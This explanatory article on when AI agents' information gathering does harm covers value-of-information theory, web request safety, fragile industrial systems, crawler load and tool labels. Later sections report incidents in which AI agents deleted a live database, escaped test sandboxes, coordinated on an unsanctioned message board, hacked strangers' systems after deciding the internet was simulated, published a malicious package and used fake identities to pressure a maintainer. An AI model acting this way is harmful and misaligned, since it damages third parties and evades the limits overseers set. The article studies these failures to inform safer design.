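# Hazards of information gathering by AI agents

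## What an agent gains by looking first, and when looking is safe

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as reading files, running commands, searching the web and sending messages. Much of this activity is information gathering, as when the agent opens a file to see what is in it, runs a test to see whether a change works, or asks the user what a vague request meant. Gathering information is usually the careful thing to do, but it is also an action and can cause harm. A test can break the system under test, a question can tip off the person who hears it, and some facts are dangerous to have. Researchers who study these hazards ask when finding out does more harm than good, and how an agent could tell such cases from the far more common ones in which it should check first.

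*'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) describes an incident in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The company's coding agent (Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) was doing a routine job in the staging environment, the copy of a system in which developers try things out. It hit a mismatch in its login credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. This also deleted the live customer database, in about nine seconds.

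The agent could have looked first. When the founder, Jer Crane, asked it for an explanation, it replied that it had not checked whether the staging and live systems shared the volume's ID, or read Railway's documentation on volumes, according to the reply quoted by Jacobs in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. A language model's account of its own conduct is weak evidence of why it acted, but the agent could have made both checks, and neither would have altered any data. Reading the documentation would at least have shown how much was at stake. In the help thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee answering another customer quoted the documentation's warning about the same command: "This will permanently delete the volume and all its data." At the time, the command ran immediately and had no undo. Railway did manage to recover PocketOS's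 data, and Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company now holds every deletion for 48 hours so that customers can undo it.

A probe is any action an agent takes mainly to learn something, from reading a file to running an experiment. A side effect is a change an action causes that isn't part of its purpose. The value of information is how much better the agent expects to do if it learns something before choosing than if it chooses now. For PocketOS's agent, the two checks were probes with next to no side effects, and their value was large because one possible result would have stopped it from deleting the database.

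### Putting a number on a look

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write the quantity out for a language-model agent that has to decide whether to put a question to its user. The agent begins with beliefs b, which give a probability to each thing the user might want. The expected utility of an act is the average of its payoffs, weighted by those probabilities. Let V(b) be the expected utility of the best act available under beliefs b, which is what the agent can expect if it acts now. If it asks instead, and hears answer y, its beliefs shift to b_y and a different act may come out best. The value of asking is then

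VoI = Σ_y P(y) · V(b_y) − V(b)

The sum runs over the possible answers because the agent does not yet know which one it will get. Dong and colleagues then subtract a penalty for the user's time and effort. Their agent asks the question with the highest net value if that value is above zero, and otherwise proceeds with the task. They compared it with agents that asked a fixed number of questions or kept asking until they reached a set level of confidence, using guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. The formula matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. A confidence threshold does not account for the stakes, so an 80% threshold that is high enough for guessing an animal would be far too low for diagnosing a disease.

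### Good's theorem

If we ignore the resources spent on looking, the expected gain from looking first is never negative. This is Good's theorem, named after the statistician I. J. Good, who published a proof in 1967.

Good was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised ten years earlier. Suppose a racehorse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given that fact plus many more. Ayer's puzzle was why a bettor should prefer the second probability when each is correct relative to its evidence. Good replied that a bettor who uses more evidence can expect to do at least as well. Ramsey (1990), in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, had already proved a version of this in the 1920s, in a manuscript that stayed unpublished for decades. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a close forerunner in a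 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

Good's theorem applies to an agent that maximises expected utility and updates its beliefs by conditionalization, meaning that when it learns a fact, its new probability for a hypothesis equals its old probability for the hypothesis given that fact. If such an agent can make an observation before choosing from a set of acts, and observing does not itself reduce its utility, then the expected utility of observing first is at least as high as that of choosing now. It is strictly higher unless one act is best whatever the agent observes.

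In *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2016) set the proof out as a grid. Each row is an act, each column is a possible result of the probe, and each cell holds the expected utility of that act given that result. An agent that chooses without looking can expect the average of the row it picks, weighted by the probability of each column, so it picks the row with the highest average. An agent that looks first learns which column it is in and picks the highest cell there, so before looking it can expect the weighted average of those highest cells.

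Choosing now: max_j Σ_k P(E_k) · EU(A_j given E_k)

Looking first: Σ_k P(E_k) · max_j EU(A_j given E_k)

Here A_j is an act and E_k a result. The two lines differ only in the order of the maximum and the average, and the second is never smaller. If A* is the row with the highest average, then the highest cell in each column is at least as high as A*'s cell, since A*'s cell is one of the candidates. This holds in every column, so the average of the maxima is at least as large as A*'s average, which is the maximum of the averages. This is the inequality the theorem requires.

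Ye, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, considers someone deciding whether to take an umbrella to work. Without a forecast, there are two plans, to take it or leave it. With a forecast, there are four: take it regardless, leave it regardless, take it only if the forecast is rain, or take it only if the forecast is dry. The last plan makes no sense, but the original two are still available. A free look only adds options, and an agent that reliably picks the best option loses nothing by having more of them.

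### The urn bet

Bradley and Steele illustrate the theorem with a gamble. Urn X holds ten black marbles and urn Y holds ten white ones. Someone tosses a fair coin to pick an urn and draws a marble from it. The agent may bet on black, which brings 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white, or decline and get 0. Before deciding, it can find out for free which urn was picked.

| | Urn X (probability 0.5) | Urn Y (probability 0.5) | Average |
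|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on black | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best act in each column | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

Without looking, the agent should bet, since its expected payoff is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1. If it looks, it will bet on urn X and decline on urn Y, for an expected payoff of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5. The information is therefore worth 0.5, but only on average and before the agent looks. If it looks and finds urn Y, its expected payoff drops from 1 to 0.

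Looking is valuable here only if it could change whether the agent bets. Bradley and Steele also consider a mixed version, with eight black and two white marbles in X and the reverse in Y. Betting on X is now worth 2.2 and betting on Y is worth −0.2, so the agent that looks still declines on Y. Its expected payoff is 1.1 instead of 1, so looking is worth only 0.1. If the split is seven to three, betting on Y is worth 0.2, so the agent bets whichever urn it finds and looking is worth nothing. The agent still learns quite a lot, since the probability of black moves from 50% to either 70% or 30%, but this doesn't change its decision.

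A probe can teach an agent a lot and still have no value, and current agents are not good at telling which probes are worthwhile. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) built 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and staffing shifts, in which an operator knows facts that are missing from the records. Optimization software works out whether each missing fact would change the best plan. In a candy-blending task, for instance, the true price of maltose changes the best recipe, but the true price of glucose syrup only lowers the profit, so an agent that knows the other facts gains nothing by asking about glucose syrup. The four frontier models in the study uncovered 39–52% of the facts that changed the best plan and 32–41% of those that did not. Their first plans were impossible to carry out on 58–98% of tasks, compared with 5–28% when the researchers supplied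 every fact at the start.

An agent can make better decisions about when to ask a question by explicitly estimating the question's value. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant called REVOIR that estimates the gain from asking, compares it with acting at once, and takes the better option. They prove a result related to Good's theorem, that asking is never worse than acting immediately, ignoring any penalty for asking and provided the assistant considers enough candidate actions. On a household planning task with simulated users, REVOIR met 56–59% of the users' preferences, against 44% for a system fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. In a question-answering task where users could easily correct a wrong answer, REVOIR often answered straight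 away because a correction would provide the same information as asking. Ordinary reasoning models were worse at judging when to ask, and they asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased.

### When the look can do harm

In the urn bet, looking had no downside. Suppose now that the urns stand on a shaky shelf, so that finding out which one the coin picked carries a 2% chance of causing a loss of 40. The expected harm is 0.02 × 40 = 0.8, which is more than the 0.5 the information is worth. An agent that looks can expect 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7, less than the 1 it can expect from betting blind, so it should not look.

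The probe stops being worthwhile well before the chance of harm reaches 2%. With a possible loss of 40, the limit is 1.25%, and in the version with mixed urns, where the look is worth 0.1, it is 0.25%. Risks of this size are hard to notice from experience. An agent that ran the 2% probe thirty times would have a 55% chance of seeing no harm, and might well conclude that the probe was safe.

None of this contradicts Good's theorem, which covers only probes that are free in a strict sense. The probe must use no resources and leave the payoffs and the world unchanged. Nobody else can respond to it, and the agent must reason well afterwards and have a single probability for each event. Each of these conditions can fail in everyday life, and later sections describe how they fail when AI agents deal with systems, people and adversaries.

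The most obvious reason not to look first is that looking can take money or time, or mean missing an opportunity. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, call information "free" only when getting it does none of these. Neth remarks in *Rational Aversion to Information* that nobody thinks you must read all the reviews before buying a vacuum cleaner, or think for long before braking at a red light.

A probe can also change what the decision depends on. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* takes its example from an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment. When the moment comes, Abbott asks again whether the match is dry, and Costello says he is sure because he lit it a little while ago. In the grid, the row "strike the match" had a high value before the test and has none after it, whatever the result.

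Sometimes looking leaves the world unchanged, but the knowledge itself lowers the payoff. Bradley and Steele mention a friend who offers to tell you how your novel ends, and Schwarz (2021), in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, turns this into a decision problem. You can read a crime novel or a biography, and you prefer the crime novel for its suspense. Before choosing, you may read a plot summary that reveals the villain. Suppose the novel is worth 10 to you unspoiled and 2 spoiled, and the biography is worth 6. Choosing now gets you the novel, worth 10, while reading the summary first leads you to choose the biography, worth 6, even though the summary is accurate, free and leaves the novel unchanged. Your enjoyment depends on not knowing who the villain is, so the summary lowers the novel's value in every column of the grid, whoever the villain turns out to be.

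Other people may respond to a probe as well. A shopper who keeps asking an antiques dealer about the same lamp may find that the price has gone up. (Decision theorists have a stranger version, in which someone has predicted whether you will look and set the payoffs accordingly.)

Skyrms points out that the proof also requires an agent to be certain that it will update correctly on the result and then choose the best act. Neth thinks that hardly anyone is entitled to that certainty, and imagines a charming stranger at a racetrack who offers an opinion on the horses. You could listen and then ignore him, but only if you trust yourself to do so. In the urn bet, suppose an agent that looks has probability q of drawing the wrong conclusion, in which case it declines to bet on urn X and bets on urn Y. It can then expect 1.5 − 2q from looking, so it does better to bet blind once q passes 25%. Even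 an agent that would reason perfectly may have grounds to refuse the information, because the decision to look depends on how well it expects to reason.

Even careful reasoning may not make looking safe if the observation is blurred. Ahmed and Salow discuss an unmarked clock with a single hand, and Ye gives a simpler version with four positions. A glance narrows the possibilities to the hand's true position and the two next to it. If the hand is at 1, the glance leaves 4, 1 and 2. Two of those three are even, so an agent that trusts the glance will bet on "even" and lose. The same happens if the hand is at 3, and if it is at 2 or 4, the agent will bet on "odd" and lose. Without looking, the agent would not have bet. The example depends on the disputed premise that the agent cannot tell exactly which three positions the glance leaves open. If it could, it would know that the hand was at the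 middle one.

The last condition is that the agent assigns a single probability to each event. Some agents are better described by a set of probability functions, and Bradley and Steele show that under some decision rules such an agent will even pay to avoid free information. Similarly, a patient may want to avoid a scan if two doctors they trust agree on a treatment today but would disagree about it after the scan, whatever it showed.

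How much these exceptions damage the theorem depends partly on how you count costs. Wheeler describes a common view among Bayesians that the supposed exceptions are just cases where learning has a hidden cost, and that once you count it, you have an ordinary trade-off. This works well for the match and the novel, but less well for the stranger at the racetrack, where every bet pays exactly what it did before and the only thing in doubt is which bet you will place after hearing him. And an agent in the middle of a task can't weigh a cost it hasn't noticed, just as Costello did not think of his test as a trade-off at all.

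## Probes that disturb the systems they touch

A person who strikes a match to test it can predict that this will use it up. The effects of an agent's actions on a computer are often harder to predict, because the same kind of request can display a page on one system and delete it on another. A query can also make a fragile machine fail, and requests that are harmless individually can overload a server in large numbers.

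### Safe requests on the web

Every request a browser sends to a website begins with a method, a word for what the sender wants. GET asks for a page, POST submits data, such as a form, and DELETE asks the site to remove something. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the current standard for these requests, also known as RFC 9110, defines a method as safe if it is essentially read-only, meaning that the sender neither requests nor expects any change on the server. Reasonable use of a safe method should also cause no harm, loss of property or unusual burden. GET is safe, as are the less familiar HEAD, OPTIONS and TRACE. The category exists so that programs can fetch pages automatically, for instance to build a search index, without a person approving each request.

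The standard calls a method idempotent if sending the same request several times has the same intended effect as sending it once. All safe methods are idempotent, but not all idempotent methods are safe. DELETE, for example, is idempotent because deleting a page a second time has no further effect. If the connection drops, an agent can resend a DELETE without making things worse, but this doesn't justify sending the request in the first place.

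Fielding's definition of a safe request covers only what the sender asked for, so a server may still do something harmful in response. Most servers add a line to a log file for every request, and Fielding notes that the log can fill the available storage and make the server fail. Selecting an advertisement often sends a safe request that charges the advertiser. These requests still count as safe because the sender did not ask for the side effect and "cannot be held accountable for it". Good's theorem applies only to probes that leave the world unchanged, so being safe in Fielding's sense is not enough.

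In May 2005 some people lost data because of this gap. Google had just released Web Accelerator, a program that sped up browsing by fetching the pages behind links before the user clicked them. Signal v. Noise's *Google Web Accelerator* (2005) describes the effect on Backpack, an online organizer made by the company behind the blog. Users reported that their pages were disappearing. Backpack's "delete" buttons were ordinary links, and the accelerator followed them like any other. It also bypassed the "Are you sure?" box, which was a separate script in the browser. The company fixed the problem by blocking the accelerator's requests. In the comments, one reader reported losing important leads from a company database, and another could not stay signed in to webmail because the accelerator kept following the sign-out link.

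Several commenters blamed the company for putting deletion behind a GET request. David Heinemeier Hansson, one of its programmers, replied that the shortcut had seemed harmless on pages behind a login, which developers had treated as out of reach of automated programs. Willison (2005), in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, pointed out that the standard then in force only advised that GET "SHOULD NOT" do more than retrieve, which allows exceptions. Under Fielding's stricter version, if a link such as "page?do=delete" performs an unsafe action, the site's owner must disable that action for GET requests.

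Search engines had been following links for years, but they could not sign in to private accounts. The accelerator ran in the browser of someone who had already signed in. This makes the episode relevant to AI agents, many of which now work with their users' passwords and permissions.

The prober can't easily fix this, because a link's address does not reliably show what the link does. *Google Web Accelerator* (October 2005), a message on a WordPress developers' mailing list, reported that the accelerator was skipping encrypted pages and any address containing a question mark. Skipping addresses with question marks would have avoided "page?do=delete", but it also rules out many harmless searches and misses addresses like "/delete/12". Bicking, in *Google at it again*, complained that a later version had made the problem worse.

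*The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) defines a new method that sends content for the server to process, as POST does, but is meant to be safe and idempotent. A program can use it to mark a complicated search as a read. Whether the search really is a read still depends on the website, because web server software cannot enforce safety by itself and the application has to be written to ensure it (MDN, *Safe (HTTP Methods)*).

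### Scans of physical equipment

Industrial controllers are computers that run machinery such as robots, pumps and valves. The US standards body NIST publishes separate security guidance for them, currently Stouffer, Pease and colleagues' *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). Some controllers are so fragile that a message any office computer would handle easily can disrupt them.

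A ping sweep, one of the mildest probes, sends a short message to every address on a network and records which ones reply. During a sweep of one network that controlled robotic arms, an arm that had been in standby became active and swung through 180 degrees. A person in the room happened to be out of its reach. At a chip factory, someone ran a sweep to inventory the machines on the network. It caused a system controlling production to hang, which destroyed $50,000 worth of wafers. A gas utility hired consultants to test the security of its office network, and they strayed into a part directly connected to the control system. The test locked up the control system, and the utility could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

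In these cases, nobody had told the equipment to do anything. A likely explanation is that manufacturers built many older controllers to exchange a small set of messages with a few known machines, and the controllers' software can freeze or misbehave when anything else arrives. The accidents happened more than twenty years ago and newer equipment may be sturdier, but factories often keep a controller in service for decades.

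Small risks also add up over a sweep. Suppose a network has 500 devices, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing when it receives a ping. The chance that at least one device fails is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. An agent that considered each ping separately would see a negligible risk every time.

The consultants at the gas utility, by contrast, misjudged where the office network ended. PocketOS's coding agent made a similar mistake when it deleted a staging volume that the live system was also using. Both actions might have been fine if the boundaries had been where the consultants and the agent thought they were.

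### Many small requests

Too many requests can harm even a site that follows the rule about safe requests. In the 2005 discussion at Signal v. Noise, a reader, Jacob Harris, warned that the accelerator could multiply a site's load even if every link it followed was a harmless read, and asked whether other developers' sites could handle twenty times their usual traffic overnight. Another reader had built systems that locked a record whenever someone opened it for editing, so a program that opened every record would have locked everybody else out.

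AI companies' crawlers, which are programs that copy web pages mostly to collect training data, have since produced this kind of load on a large scale. In a 2025 post quoted in Pixel Envy's *How Crawlers Impact the Operations of the Wikimedia Projects*, Birgit Mueller, Chris Danis and Giuseppe Lavagetto of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that the bandwidth used for downloading images and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024. They attributed the growth largely to automated programs gathering images for AI models. According to the Foundation's *Bot traffic at Wikimedia*, crawlers also target its bug tracker and code review site, which few ordinary readers would visit.

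Bots put more load on Wikimedia's servers per page view than people do. In a passage from the same post, quoted in jsr6720's *Robots all the way down*, the foundation attributes at least 65% of its most resource-intensive traffic to bots, although bots account for only about 35% of page views. If we take both figures at face value, the average bot page view produces roughly three and a half times as much of this traffic as the average human one. heise online's *AI scrapers strain Wikipedia* explains that Wikimedia stores popular pages in several data centers, and only requests for less popular ones go through to the central data center, which takes more resources. People mostly read the same pages, while crawlers try to fetch everything, so a larger share of crawler requests reaches the central data center.

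The harm from load tends to appear suddenly, once the spare capacity is gone. The Signpost (2025) reprinted Wikimedia's account of what happened when Jimmy Carter died in December 2024. His English Wikipedia page had more than 2.8 million views in a day, which the servers could manage. But quite a few people also played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, and network traffic doubled. For about an hour, a few of Wikimedia's internet connections were full and pages loaded slowly. According to heise online, the foundation blamed AI crawlers, even though human viewers caused the surge. The crawlers had presumably already used much of the capacity that Wikimedia keeps for such events.

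*Mining the commons*, published in *Internet Policy Review* in 2026, still relies on these load figures from 2025, but it also discusses newer deals that Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and others have made to pay Wikimedia for access. The deals can be read as cost recovery. In value-of-information terms, a price makes the company gathering the information account for a cost that used to fall on someone else.

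An agent that looks up one article for one user adds almost nothing to this load, so the load is a poor reason to skip a useful check. But the agent cannot see how many other agents are making similar requests. Unless the site slows down or returns an error with an instruction to wait, the agent will estimate that its request does almost no harm, whether the site is idle or about to fail.

### Why agents probe by acting

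The accelerator, the ping sweeps and the crawlers were only supposed to read. AI agents often do more than read, because running a command is often the most direct way to find out what it does. Documentation can be missing or out of date, and what an agent learned in training about how a command usually works may not hold for the system it is using.

*Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents explore in this way. Agents had up to 100 steps to look around each of three simulated text worlds (a household, a science lab and a crafting game), with no task to complete. Each agent's score was the share of a checklist of places, objects and possible actions that it discovered. A single small model then attempted tasks using each agent's notes. Claude Opus 4.5 covered about 90% of the checklist, and its notes raised the small model's success rate by 8.6 percentage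 points. Three small open models covered 22–31%, and their notes slightly lowered the success rate. Notes from shallow exploration can therefore be worse than no notes, because they may mislead the agent that uses them.

Small models improved when Ye and colleagues rewarded them for exploring as well as for finishing tasks. One model completed 77.2% of its tasks after this training, compared with 73.9% after training on tasks alone. When it could explore first, it completed 79.5%. In a simulated bedroom, an agent trained this way learned that it could carry only one object at a time when it tried to pick up a laptop while holding a book. It then opened drawers and moved objects around, covering 87% of the checklist in 49 steps, while an agent trained only on tasks quit after one step.

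The exploration prompt includes the instruction "Do not assume how an action behaves -- execute it and observe the actual result." The agent must also keep track of which actions are reversible, but because all findings must come from direct interaction, it can learn that an action is irreversible only by taking it. The reward also encourages trying actions, since the agent gets credit for discovering a possible action only after successfully carrying it out.

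This is a sensible way to explore a simulated bedroom, where the worst result of a bad guess is a wasted step. On PocketOS's system, an agent following the same instruction could have deleted the volume to find out what the delete command did. The first half of the instruction is good advice even there, but a reward given only for executed actions gives an agent no reason to read the manual first. For practical use of such agents, Ye and colleagues recommend permission controls, monitoring, constrained environments and human oversight of high-stakes actions. An agent may also misjudge which kind of environment it is in, as happened in several 2026 tests covered in the next section.

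### What happened when agents had real tools

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents with real email accounts, a chat server, file storage and largely unrestricted control of their own virtual machines. The agents used Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make them fail.

Some of the failures began with requests to check something. A researcher asked Ash, an agent owned by someone else, to look for recently modified files and keep looking until nothing had changed. Ash found one, waited about three minutes and stopped, which was reasonable. The researcher then asked it to write the time of its latest check into a file and to monitor that file for signs that it was out of date, so each check changed the file Ash was checking. Ash started two background scripts, one to update the file and one to watch it, gave neither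 a stopping condition, and announced that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files instead of one, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and conflicts between the scripts, but it left the two existing scripts running.

In another test, a researcher told Ash and a second agent, Flux, to respond to each other's messages with a follow-up question. They kept this up for at least nine days, and Flux set up a recurring job to check for new messages indefinitely. The conversation used about 60,000 tokens (the pieces of text, usually a little shorter than a word, that language models process), fewer than a coding agent can use in a single session. The missing end point worries me more than the expense, because further checks soon become worthless while each one costs as much as the last.

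The storage test did damage more quickly. A researcher asked two other agents, Doug and Mira, to remember all their conversations with her, and each began keeping a file that grew with every exchange. She then sent about ten emails with attachments of roughly 10 MB each, and the mail server stopped working. Neither agent had warned its owner that storage was filling up. This resembles Fielding's example of a log file that crashes a server, although here the attachments probably did far more of the damage than the agents' notes.

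Ash was also responsible for the most destructive case. It had agreed to keep a researcher's (fictional) password secret, and she asked it to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it looked for alternatives and proposed resetting the whole email account. It asked her to confirm, and when she did, it wiped its local mail setup, which its owner had to reinstall by hand. The email was still in the mailbox at Proton Mail, the provider. Asking for confirmation is normally a good probe, but the researcher had no authority over the account, and Ash could not learn from her answer where the email was stored. Checking the provider's mailbox would have shown that the reset would not delete the email.

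Shapira and colleagues provoked these failures on purpose, in an early and often buggy setup, and did not try to estimate failure rates. Their cases show that agents can turn a request to check or remember something into a lasting burden on a system, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

### Labels on tools

One way to prevent such accidents is to tell the agent in advance which of its tools can change things. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A program called a server offers the agent a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it accepts. Since March 2025, the server has also been able to attach labels:

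| Label | Meaning when true | Assumed if the label is missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
| destructiveHint | The tool may delete or overwrite things, as well as add them | True |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same inputs has no further effect | False |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside systems, such as the web | True |

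By default, an unlabelled tool counts as potentially destructive. An application can use the labels to run read-only calls automatically and ask the user before running any others.

This is much the same distinction as the one between GET and DELETE, and it has the same weakness. Whoever offers the tool also writes the label, and the protocol doesn't check that it is true. The specification treats all four labels as hints, which applications are not to trust unless they trust the server. An author can label a deletion tool as read-only, either maliciously or by accident. Backpack's developers accidentally did more or less this when they put deletion behind an ordinary link.

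An accurate label can still be too coarse, because it applies to a tool and not to a particular call. A tool that runs database commands can look up a customer with one command and erase the customer table with the next. Its author has to label it destructive, so the user has to approve every harmless lookup and may stop reading the requests. The labels also don't cover how much load a tool puts on a system or how fragile that system is. A tool that runs ping sweeps or downloads every image on Wikimedia could accurately be labeled read-only.

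Limiting what a tool can do is safer than relying on how its commands are labelled. If the agent's database account has no write permission, a mislabelled command returns an error and leaves the data intact. PocketOS's agent had access that let it delete the volume, and a label on the command would not have removed that access. Some tools also offer a dry run, which shows what an action would do without doing it. Permissions are less useful against excessive load, where a cap on the number of requests works better. They are also less useful on a network of old controllers, where an agent that needs an inventory should first ask the operators whether they already have one.

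## Agents that probe real systems they take for a simulation

An agent that tries out actions to see what they do needs to know whether it is in a simulation or a live system, and it may have to probe the system to find out. In several cybersecurity tests in 2026, AI agents broke into strangers' computers because they either wrongly concluded that they were in a simulation or never considered whether they were.

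Many of these tests were capture-the-flag exercises. The tester sets up a fictional network, hides a piece of secret text (the flag) on one of the machines, and asks the agent to break in and retrieve it. AI companies run such tests to learn how dangerous a model could be, usually without the filters that block hacking in the released product.

### The incidents

OpenAI disclosed the first case on July 21. Several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from the nonprofit AI evaluator METR, describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI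 and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of them joined the attack. They apparently wanted to find out how the test's scoring program worked, which would make the attack itself a probe.

Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces the three incidents it found to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that built the tests. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) adds a fourth incident, for a total of seven runs in which a Claude model gained unauthorized access to someone else's systems. None of the prompts listed which systems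 were part of the exercise. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts (the saved records of what a model wrote and did) found nothing else as severe.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, so the total is a poor guide to how often agents behave this way.

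### Testing whether the internet was real

One of the models in Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model, did pause to consider whether it was in a simulation or a real system. It was roughly as capable as Mythos 5, and Anthropic did not intend to release it.

The model spent its first 470 or so actions attacking its assigned target, as intended. Then the test software shut the target machine down, because it was set to run for only 24 hours. While looking for the missing machine, the model reached the public internet. It used about 50,000 tokens trying to work out whether this internet was real. Its experiments showed that the security certificates, which websites use to prove their identity, were genuine. But a well-known public storage site was missing, and some replies came back faster than seemed possible over a long distance. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed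 replica of the entire internet, with the clock set to a future date.

After deciding this, the agent scanned about 9,000 targets. It assumed the organizers had set up the machines near its old target for other contestants, but those machines belonged to unrelated companies. It tried to break into several and got into one, where it downloaded files and installed a remote-control script. Hundreds of actions after its first break-in attempts, it came across the name of a company it recognized as real, declared the company out of scope, and stopped.

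To check how ambiguous the evidence was, Anthropic showed each piece separately to another copy of the same model. The copy classified 66% of the pieces as signs of the real internet. During the original run, the model had classified 31% that way, 38% as signs of a simulation and 24% as ambiguous, and gave no interpretation of the rest.

Some of this gap may be legitimate. Anthropic had told the original model that it was offline, which is a good reason to distrust signs of a connection. But the model also seems to have applied different standards to the two kinds of evidence. When Anthropic's researchers put this to it in replays, it conceded at least some bias every time, and in 28% of its answers it changed its mind and concluded that the internet was real. (The question practically accused it of bias, so the concessions are weaker evidence than the comparison with the fresh copy.)

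In a replay, researchers restart a model from some point in a saved transcript, often after editing the transcript, and watch what the model does next. When Anthropic replayed the testing period, the model decided in 75% of the replays that it was in a simulation, so the original mistake was not a fluke.

The replica theory was also hard to test. A perfect copy of the internet would give the same results as the internet itself, so a genuine-looking certificate cannot count against the theory, while any oddity counts in its favor. At one point the model found a service enforcing its usual rules and took this as a sign of how faithful the replica was. When experiments can't distinguish between two theories, an agent has to rely on how plausible each one was to begin with. A misconfigured network is much more plausible than a copy of the whole internet made for a hacking exercise.

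In the urn bet, looking was no longer worthwhile once the agent had more than a 25% chance of misreading the result. The research model misread its results in three replays out of four. The experiments themselves were harmless, but they gave the model false confidence in a wrong answer to act on, and it might have done less damage if it had stayed unsure.

In its July report, Anthropic presented the model's eventual decision to stop as an encouraging sign. The LessWrong post *claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals* objected that the model had already done a great deal of damage by then. Replays also gave reason for doubt, since the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time when restarted at the moment it had recognized the company. It never did so when a made-up name replaced the company's real one, but always did when a sentence saying the target was real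 was added to its reasoning.

With a 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, the model would have an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions if each stretch of ten were independent. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

### Giving the agent a way out

Better evidence only partly solved the problem. When researchers replayed the testing period with only unambiguous signs that the internet was real, the model left the real targets alone every time. But each time it also looked for another target that might be simulated, and it could have made the same mistake with any new candidate.

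The model had no approved way to give up, so Anthropic ran replays with an added instruction that let it end the task with a command if a fault in the environment had made the task impossible. The model had to give a valid reason and would not be penalized. In replays that started when the model discovered that its target was gone, it quit within four turns 100% of the time. In replays that started later, when it was debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time. The option worked better before the model had developed an elaborate theory under which the task could continue.

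An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to use such an exit in the real incident. After accidentally knocking its own target off the network, it saw that the task was impossible and entered a command to abort. The command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's test software. The model tried to give up seven more times, but between attempts it kept searching, entered a stranger's machine, and read one person's private information. No human took part during these runs, so it could not ask anyone what to do.

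Training can also teach a model to give up when it should. Anthropic has built exercises that make an ordinary task impossible for a legitimate reason and reward the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. While developing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained one version with a few early exercises of this kind and another without them. The version without them was also penalized during training for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it to its partners as Mythos 5.

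Anthropic now regards leaving the exercises out as a mistake. In a follow-up experiment, it finished training a partly trained Mythos 5 with a broader set of exercises. This version averaged about 2.8 on a test of biased reasoning scored from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the Mythos 5 that Anthropic had chosen. A penalty for unnecessary questions is understandable, since many questions are of little use, but a developer that applies one has to make sure the model still asks the necessary ones.

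### Evidence that changes the answer but not the action

Mythos 5 caused the incident that worried Anthropic most. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that routinely check new packages. One firm's system leaked its login credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into that firm's live database.

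Early in the run, Mythos 5 had noted that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real, and would be "NOT okay". It then dismissed the concern, partly because the systems' calendars showed 2026, which it took for a staged date. Unlike the research model, it never ran systematic tests. When the security firms' scanners installed its package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

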